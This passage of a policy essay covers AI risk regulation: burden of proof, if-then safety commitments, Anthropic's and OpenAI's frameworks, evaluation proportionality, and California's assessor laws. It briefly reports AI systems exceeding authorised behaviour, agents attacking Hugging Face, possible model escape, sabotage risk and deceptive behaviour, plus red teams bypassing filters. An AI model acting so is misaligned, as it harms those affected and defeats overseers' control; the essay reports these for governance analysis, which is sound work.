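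This is a good answer to Sunstein when a company can test for the danger. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so putting the burden of proof on its developer would amount to a ban of unknown length. Druzin and colleagues would still keep AI products off the market until developers fully understood the products' potential adverse effects. They acknowledge that a reversed burden of proof does not yet have enough support in international law. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to read one into the treaty at issue.

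Druzin and colleagues take their justification from Christopher Weeramantry, a judge on the same court, who argued that the party creating a danger often has most of the information about it. This is a good reason to make developers disclose what they know, but a weaker reason to make them prove safety, because a developer can share all its data and still not know whether a model is safe.

Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. Druzin and colleagues cite his later book, *Laws of Fear*, in which he accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, provided that regulators choose the cheapest effective measures. Narayanan and Kapoor instead argue that because nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, the state should not use that risk to justify restricting people.

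Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger is plausible enough to act on. Even the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein attacks requires some scientific plausibility. Druzin and colleagues think the number of worried experts is sufficient, while Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the scenarios behind SB 1047 as "speculative fiction". Expert concern is a reason to investigate, but by itself it doesn't show how the catastrophe would happen. The geologists at Mount St. Helens, by contrast, could have explained how an eruption would happen.

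In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik objects to placing a heavy burden of proof on either side, because doing so can lead to extreme conclusions. He would weigh the likely gains and losses instead, and he thinks this still justifies a high degree of caution about new and transformative technologies. His objection applies equally to Casado, who puts the burden on whoever wants a new rule, and to the Wingspread Statement.

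### Procedural duties and substantive limits

The loss of potential benefits is a serious objection to a ban but a much weaker one to a form that a company has to fill in. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is procedural. For AI, a substantive rule would forbid a company to train or release a certain model, while a procedural rule would require it to register the model, test it or report the results.

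Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive limit. But they see it as a reason to impose procedural duties, because those duties produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 goals for such procedural rules. The distinction also means that they disagree with the "Path" proposal less than it seems, since the seventeen researchers who made it asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy.

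Selecting the wrong models does less harm when a rule is procedural, such as a registration requirement. Newsom and the seventeen researchers criticised laws that select models by their cost or the computing power used to train them. Casper and colleagues concede that these can be poor proxies for risk, but defend using them to decide which models must be registered. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law covers ten models, of which only two are dangerous. If registration costs $50,000 per model, the law wastes $400,000 on the eight harmless ones. If the law bans all ten, and each harmless model would have been worth $100 million to its users, the mistake costs $800 million. Either law would also miss a dangerous model below the threshold.

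The developers mainly object that even procedural duties are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that risk assessments are among the most demanding items on their list, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry them out. That is a good answer for the largest companies, but not for a small one that has made no such promise and has no staff to do the work. Exempting small developers would help, but it would mean learning less about their models.

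Others fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the information that stricter rules were necessary, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. They are right that a legislature would still have to decide to tighten the rules, but some procedural duties restrict companies without further legislation. If a law forbids release until an outside assessor has finished testing, and only two assessors are qualified, the law may in effect ban release for months while a company waits its turn.

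The Center for AI Policy argues that even if current safety evaluations were no better than junk, this would be an argument only against substantive requirements, and governments would still need analysis and reports from developers. A government can learn from a report on a bad test, but only if the report describes the method. If the company discloses only that its model passed, officials may feel reassured for no good reason. A report also does not prevent harm by itself, since a company could comply fully with a reporting duty, disclose a serious danger and release the model anyway.

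Some people want a substantive limit on AI development now, without waiting for test results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting AI development before anyone builds a system that far surpasses human abilities. It argues that no reliable method exists for predicting when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so the halt has to come before anyone trains such a system. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of others like it.

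The proposal would also restrict some AI research, because more efficient training methods allow a smaller group of computer chips to produce an equally capable model. The authors estimate that the smallest group of chips governments must monitor would shrink to a third of its previous size each year. They hope the restriction will have almost no effect outside the field, but they admit that it may have to be fairly broad within it.

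Testing can contribute little to this plan, because nobody can test a model before training it. A developer can still test a finished model and decide to keep it private, which helps if most of the danger comes from release. But the test may come too late if the model is dangerous even inside the company, for example because it might escape or be stolen. The plan's premise that capabilities are unpredictable supports stopping early, but it also means its supporters cannot say which training run would be dangerous, so they have to stop many that would have been harmless.

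A legislator can vote for compulsory registration while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely, because registration imposes little burden and the information is useful for other purposes, such as investigating fraud. To vote for a halt, the legislator would have to think a catastrophe likely enough to outweigh the possible benefits of the models that would not be built, and believe that both the United States and China would stop.

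## The view that triggers for action should be agreed in advance

People who hold this view want governments and developers to agree now on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. That way, no one has to accept a burdensome rule before there is evidence of danger, and the parties will already have agreed on how much evidence is enough.

The main reason to decide early is that the decision-makers will have more to lose later. Suppose a company finds a dangerous capability a week before a launch. Customers are waiting, a rival may release its own model first, and the managers who interpret the result will miss their targets if they take it seriously. A year earlier, the same managers would not have known whether a rule about such results would ever hurt them, so they could have judged it more fairly. Safeguards also take time to build, and a company that knows which ones it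 will need can start early.

### From a proposal to company rules

Shevlane and colleagues set out an early version of this view in 2023. They wanted developers to test small experimental models before a large training run, use the results to forecast what the large model could do, and keep testing at regular intervals during training. If the results were concerning enough, the developer would delay or pause the run, then find the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. They also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date. But they did not specify how bad a result had to be to justify a delay or pause, so a company could follow the procedure and still decide afterwards that its result did not justify one.

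An if-then commitment fills this gap by naming in advance the result that will trigger action. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) adds that the developer must delay release or development if it needs more time to prepare the safeguards. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, so he is not a neutral judge of a system that these companies run themselves.

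Such a commitment is attractive because people can agree to it while disagreeing about how likely the danger is. Someone who expects AI to help novices make biological weapons next year will sign because the safeguards will come soon, and a sceptic who thinks it will never happen can sign too, since he expects to pay only for the tests. This agreement may not last, because as models approach the threshold, the sceptic realises that he will have to pay for the safeguards as well, which gives him a reason to start disputing the test.

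Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks too. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company has to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds, the company must not develop or deploy the model. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

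### One commitment worked through

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The test scores and dates below are invented, but the structure is his.

The capability is acting as an expert adviser to somebody who wants to make such a weapon. Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The model has crossed the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10%.

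Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because the experiment would involve making one. Researchers could run an uplift trial in which volunteers carry out the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless microbe, but that is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert advise the volunteers by text message, as a stand-in for a future model, and turn the conversations into test questions. Most companies start with a set of questions. Answering them is easier for a model than guiding a novice through the real work, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well might not be either.

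The company needs a warning level because its quick tests can only show that a model is far from the threshold. Suppose it writes 200 questions about things that go wrong in a laboratory. Biologists answer 120 correctly, and novices with a search engine answer 60. The company sets the warning level at 90, which leaves some margin for error. In March, its new model answers 110 correctly.

This result triggers two safeguards. The model must reliably withhold weapons advice, even from a determined user, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal its weights. To prevent misuse, the company trains the model to refuse and adds filters that scan questions and answers. A red team then tries to get past these protections, and the company treats them as ready only if the team fails. To prevent theft, the company can follow guidelines from RAND, an American research institute, on how much security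 it takes to keep out each type of attacker.

Suppose the company plans to release the model in June, but in May the red team gets past the filters. The company must then postpone the release until it has fixed them. If its computers are also too easy to break into, the commitment prohibits it from even storing the model. It should therefore have stopped development when the warning signs first appeared, before it had a model it could not protect.

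Much still depends on judgement, including how long the red team must keep failing before the company can call the filters reliable. Karnofsky acknowledges that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. He also thinks the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that accumulate through many small incidents.

The early company frameworks differed in how much they fixed in advance. OpenAI's had four risk levels, the highest being "critical". OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing one only if it scored "high" or lower. Google DeepMind named dangerous capabilities in advance but chose the safeguards case by case. In the example above, DeepMind would have known in March that it had to act, but would not yet have decided which safeguards to use.

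### What happened when models came close

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 is mainly for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards without confirming that any model had crossed the threshold because, like the company in the example, it could no longer show that its model was far enough below it.

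ASL-3 includes better protection against theft and classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Karnofsky quotes an earlier statement from Anthropic that its security and safety teams had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. This suggests that naming the safeguard in advance made the company prepare, although the evidence comes from the company itself, and nobody knows what it would have done without the policy. Because the safeguards were ready and affordable, Anthropic never had to choose between keeping its commitment and releasing a product.

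On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level, and restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, AFP reported.

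Even OpenAI's early rules would not necessarily have prohibited releasing Astra so soon after that designation, though the release looks like a broken promise. Those rules graded a model with its safeguards in place, while the designation evidently described what Astra could do before OpenAI restricted it. Whether the release was safe depends on how well the restrictions keep these skills from criminals, which has to be tested with safeguard evaluations rather than a capability threshold.

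OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up a planned product, so the decision is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because the result concerned how the model tends to behave, whereas the thresholds in the early frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. A company can also cancel a launch on such grounds without having promised to.

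### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and published an assessment of the first two and a half years. Anthropic (2026) counted the ASL-3 safeguards as a success. It had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to require or adopt the same safeguards. It reports that this mostly did not happen.

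One reason was that Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and concludes that the science of evaluation is not yet good enough for decisive answers.

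In the worked example, a score of 50 would have shown that the model was probably a poor adviser, but the actual score of 110 meant only that the company no longer knew whether it was. That doubt was enough reason for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own products, since it could afford them. Persuading a government to impose them on every company is harder. Casado, who wants regulators to understand the marginal risk first, would presumably not accept "we cannot rule it out" as a reason for a new law. So when a model comes near the threshold, the argument that the threshold was supposed to settle starts again.

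Anthropic also blames politics, writing that policymakers had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth. The effect of politics is difficult to separate from that of the tests' ambiguity, because a government that did not want to regulate might have ignored a clear result too.

The same problem arose with a threshold for AI research. The second version of the policy required Anthropic to write a detailed argument that a model would not pursue harmful goals of its own if the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. In the policy's public change log, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. The company still published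 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the previous one. That promise was easier to keep because it did not depend on deciding whether a model had crossed an ambiguous threshold.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This commitment held until February 2026 and applied regardless of what other companies did.

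Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its industry recommendation. For a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, the company recommends security strong enough to resist very capable attackers, but doesn't promise to achieve this alone.

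Anthropic still promises to delay, but only if it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research on this scale, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It also intends to follow its recommendations for the industry when it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. In other cases, the company writes that it would strongly consider pausing, but it has not promised to.

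Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer contribute safety research. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and terrorists use whichever has the weakest safeguards. A pause by the most careful company would not affect the terrorists, because they use another company's model. Now suppose each company has a 1% chance of losing control of a model inside its own laboratories. If one company pauses and the other two continue, the total risk falls from about 3% to about 2%. The argument is therefore stronger for misuse than for accidents, yet the promise to delay is limited in the same way for both.

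The change also reverses the effect of uncertainty. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the new rule, it has no obligation to delay if it is unsure whether a competitor is close behind. AI companies keep much of their progress secret, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no rival is close. In 2024, Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. The 2026 policy goes further, because the promise to delay applies only if Anthropic is well ahead.

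The rest of the replacement is mostly public reporting. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, must both approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on marginal risk, for instance because competitors' models are just as dangerous.

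Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at defeating its weapons filters as all the outside hackers it pays to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But the goals are not hard commitments, and missing one does not oblige Anthropic to delay a model.

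### Whether companies move the triggers

Critics of voluntary commitments suspect that companies will change a threshold when they reach it, and the history of Anthropic's policy gives them some support. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. In February 2026, two weeks after conceding that it could not easily rule out having reached the threshold for entry-level research, it adopted a version of the policy without that threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

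Even small failures to comply have led to looser rules. In a review of its first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The first policy also required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but in one area of risk the company had not designed its tests to establish this margin. It said that nobody could yet make such predictions confidently, and it updated the policy to reflect this.

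The defence is that nobody could have written good thresholds in 2023. Karnofsky warned at the outset that many of the tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two, and he described the work as "experimenting and prototyping". Some of Anthropic's revisions also made the policy clearer or stricter. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The three-day delay let Anthropic's staff elicit the model's abilities better, and a company that penalised itself for every such delay would end up rushing its tests.

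The timing of a revision doesn't show whether it was justified, because companies also learn as a model approaches a threshold. A better test is whether the new rule requires less of the company than the old one would have, and whether the reason for the change would convince somebody with nothing to gain. The new definition of a biological threshold may pass this test. Anthropic's promise to pause only if it has a lead over rivals clearly requires less than the unconditional promise it replaced. Its reason, that rivals might not stop, is serious but was just as true in 2023. The company did learn that governments were slower to act than it had hoped.

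*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it would not follow in practice. GovAI's researchers also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right. A false promise would mislead governments that relied on it, but outsiders could at least have held Anthropic to its old commitment.

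Some critics would take the power to revise triggers away from companies altogether. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine which triggers they would have written in 2020. One example is AI showing what looks like deceptive behaviour. The post argues that models have since done this, or nearly done it, so companies should now pause. It is easy to choose a trigger after models have met it, and nobody agreed to this one in 2020. Still, the exercise is a useful check on gradual drift, since people tend to set thresholds just beyond what current models can do.

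Independent graders at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, have found the frameworks weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could do much better by adopting practices already in use.

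Stelling and colleagues gave every company they assessed a score below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most also kept their discretion over important steps, for example by saying that they "may consider" pausing development. Under a rule like that, reaching a threshold does not oblige the company to do anything, so the company never needs to move the threshold. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, but where a company does not, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change reflects something the company learned or a retreat from its commitments.

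These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a badly written document would score poorly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite, which could have raised or lowered its score. The graders criticise companies for measuring risk relative to competitors, as Anthropic now partly does, but they give credit for independent oversight, which it has strengthened. The law may encourage vagueness, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and the easiest way to avoid a violation is to promise very little.

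In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which contains its newest thresholds, treats a doubled rate of progress as one sign that AI has automated AI research. But it compares the current rate with the fastest one that Anthropic sustained without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. METR's finding therefore does not by itself show that the company has crossed the threshold.

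That same week, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on the Swedish news site Techkoll. The timing suggests that the threshold for automated research was the reason, but this is an inference from a second-hand report. Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time that week, so a delay would now cost its new shareholders money too. When trading opened, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control. He attached no condition about competitors, so his promise is broader than the written policy. But he named no test, so nobody outside the company could show that he had broken it.

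In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supplements such promises with proposed principles for legislation. He writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Karnofsky had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. He did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulators eventually to impose stricter rules than developers would choose for themselves.

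## The view that law should first produce the evidence

People who hold this view want the first AI laws to make companies test their models and report what they find. Legislators would decide on stricter rules after reading the reports. Like Casado, supporters are reluctant to restrict companies on weak evidence, but they don't expect better evidence to appear by itself, because the companies hold most of it.

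A calculation with invented figures shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a new kind of model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would do $1 billion of damage. A ban would prevent the damage but cost the public $100 million in lost benefits, which is also the average cost of doing nothing. Now suppose a $5 million test can reveal whether the model is dangerous. Running the test, and banning the model only after a bad result, costs $15 million on average, which is $5 million for the test plus a 10% chance of losing the $100 million in benefits.

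The test has to be accurate and quick, though. If it misses the danger half the time, the average cost rises to $60 million. If the damage happens before the result arrives, or if nobody acts on the result, the government has wasted its $5 million.

### What companies would have to reveal

Seventeen researchers wrote the "Path" proposal, and in July 2025 they and three others published a more detailed plan for producing evidence. They want governments to encourage companies to test models before release and to let outsiders do some of the testing. They also want companies and testers to disclose the conditions of the tests, such as how much time and access the testers had, whether the company paid them and whether they were free to publish a bad result.

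The twenty researchers would require major companies to disclose their safety frameworks and test results to the public as well as governments, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens often discover harms. They also want better monitoring of AI systems after release. A US government agency's database of cyberattacks could serve as a template, but nobody has yet settled who should report an AI incident, what counts as one or who needs to know.

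Outside researchers need legal protection to contribute. To test a model's safeguards, a researcher has to try to bypass them, which the company's terms of service usually forbid. The company could close her account or sue her. The twenty researchers therefore support a "safe harbor", a rule that shields people who follow agreed procedures and report flaws responsibly.

Their plan makes disclosure compulsory but only encourages testing, so a company that tests very little would have very little to disclose.

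Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require both. Their 15 goals for procedural rules would produce several kinds of evidence:

- Which models exist. Companies would register their most advanced models, describe each model's scale and intended uses, and document the computing power they use.
- How dangerous the models are. The company would assess the risks, an independent third party would do the same, and a government institute would carry out its own research and evaluations.
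- What the company is doing about the danger. It would report its plans for reducing risk, its security measures and its procedures for shutting a model down.
- What happens once people use the models. Companies would monitor uses and effects, report serious incidents and label AI-generated content so that investigators can trace it.
- Whether the paperwork is any good. The public would see redacted documents and the authorities would see full ones, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.

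The court comparison is the most unusual of these. Suppose a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer. If three competitors had documented a test for this kind of attack and the developer had not, the court could treat the missing test as a sign of carelessness. Casper and colleagues expect companies to take more care if they know this could happen. The comparison might also encourage companies to copy each other's tests when they could have designed better ones.

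In February 2025, Casper and colleagues surveyed six countries and the EU and found that none of the seven gave courts this power or fully required independent risk assessments. They judged that the EU fully met nine of the 15 goals and that the United States fully met one, because it had a government institute.

### The laws so far

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom consulted experts, who outlined an approach called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). He then signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which built on their recommendations. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that lawmakers trust companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, but give public bodies the power to check the companies'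 claims. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The California Legislature's summary of the bill also lists a duty to tell the state about assessments of catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally. This matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

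| Law | Whom it covers | What they must test or disclose | Who checks | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework, risk assessments for internal use, and serious incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General enforces the law | January 2026 |
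| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety framework and serious incidents, much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Evaluations of systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from such models; the Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | The European AI Office | August 2025 |

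The European law puts more weight on testing than California's SB 53 does. It requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice describes what a good evaluation looks like. SB 53 mainly requires a company to describe its own methods and follow them, so the company decides which tests to run. California's Attorney General can seek a fine if a company doesn't do what it said it would, but the law doesn't require an outsider to check the test results.

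SB 53 also keeps much of the evidence from the public by exempting incident reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed account of a security hole could help an attacker, and a company may write more frankly when only officials will read the report. But the exemption prevents outside researchers, whom the 2025 plan relied on to notice what officials miss, from studying the incidents.

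### How much testing a government may require

It is usually possible to design a more thorough and more expensive test, so a government that makes testing compulsory has to decide how much is enough. EU law requires the government's measures to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out what this would mean for model evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Nine of the 22 authors are affiliated with the European AI Office, which has to apply the rules, though they write in a personal capacity. Others work for organisations that develop evaluations, so they have an interest in how much testing regulators demand.

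A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, use sound measurement methods and concern a specific danger. It must also be able to detect meaningful differences between models, which a test cannot do if every model passes it.

A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes money, staff time and intrusion, such as giving testers access to sensitive parts of a model. Finally, a test is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information, a judgment that depends on how risky the model seems and how large the company is. Mougan and colleagues would also consider whether a company caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that left one week for testing before a launch would have a weak complaint about a test that takes two weeks.

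Mougan and colleagues apply these conditions to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that still fails is probably not much of a threat, but one that succeeds may only be good at an artificially easy task. BountyBench is closer to a security expert's work, but testers have to set up several computer systems to run it. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. They conclude that all three tests can be necessary, because each provides a level of information that the others can't provide more cheaply. If a fourth test cost more than BountyBench and revealed less, a regulator could not justify requiring it.

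Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap test and moving to an expensive one only if the first result is worrying or unclear. Suppose a regulator has 100 models to assess, and the cheap test costs $10,000 per model and the expensive one $300,000. Giving every model the expensive test would cost $30 million. If 80 models clearly fail the cheap test and only the other 20 take the expensive one, the total is $7 million. The saving depends on those 80 models actually lacking the abilities being tested, but a model can also fail because testers had too little access to bring out its abilities.

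This method also needs a rule for when to stop testing. Mougan and colleagues would continue until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, which they think fits the precautionary principle, a binding principle in EU law. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that evaluators may never become that confident, since even a long laboratory trial left the company unsure. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure can capture how informative a test is, and that the final decision is partly a value judgement. Their method is therefore more useful for ruling out wasteful tests than for deciding how much testing a regulator should demand.

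### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A well-designed test can still mislead if the tester has a reason to please the company. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR testified that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them (quoted in CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

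METR had already described how this pressure affects its work in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with several companies. It wrote that its reliance on good working relationships had influenced the design of the process. For instance, it offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without public notice. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication, though not for their approval. It also acknowledged that the public version leaves out some details that supported its main claims and doesn't mark every omission. METR deserves credit for these admissions, which show that an assessor can depend on a company for access even when the company has no control over the assessor's conclusions. They don't show that METR's conclusions were wrong.

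Investigators can also depend financially on the companies they investigate. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided this access for free, and that METR used a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. Without the free access, METR might have had to do a smaller investigation. But an investigator who relies on such gifts has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and a model from the same family might share the agents' weaknesses.

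The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. An assessor with five clients of similar size loses about a fifth of its work if it offends one of them, while an accountant with 500 clients can lose one with little effect.

California has passed two laws about AI assessors. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", which can test models for safety risks, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The state must certify the verifiers by January 2028, according to The Next Web. Governor Newsom told officials in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) to publish the application criteria for verifiers by May 2027.

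These laws define who is qualified to assess a model, but companies can still choose which qualified assessor to hire. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If one of three certified assessors is known to be lenient, a company can hire that one, which gives the other two a reason to be lenient as well.

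The experts who advised California in November 2026 recommended that the state license assessors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical skill. They also asked the state to consider assigning assessors to companies itself, so that an assessor's next job would not depend on whether the last company liked its report. The state officials choosing assessors would have political interests of their own, but they would not be selling the model. Licensing will be difficult to enforce while there are so few qualified assessors, because a state that revokes one licence may have nobody else to do the work. The EU has also looked for expertise outside the companies, appointing a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026.

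An assessor's independence matters less if the company wrote the standard, because a company that decides what counts as a pass is partly regulating itself. For example, a company's framework might promise to check that its model refuses weapons questions in English. An assessor could truthfully confirm that the company did this, even if the model still answered the same questions in Welsh.

People also move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote it, joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. The report's writers disclosed the moves, which don't show that it is biased, but assessors and regulators will often have to judge the work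 of former colleagues or possible future employers.

### California's next step

*Trust but Verify* came out on 10 November 2026. Six days later, California's Government Operations Agency published its own recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Both aim to improve on SB 53, but they differ in how much they still leave to the companies.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as a "critical first step" towards better evidence. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much of their advice is about running the existing law well, such as how detailed a company's framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

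California's advisers propose replacing much of the trust in AI companies with independent testing. The state would set minimum standards and require this testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to a summary from Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed assessors would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours.

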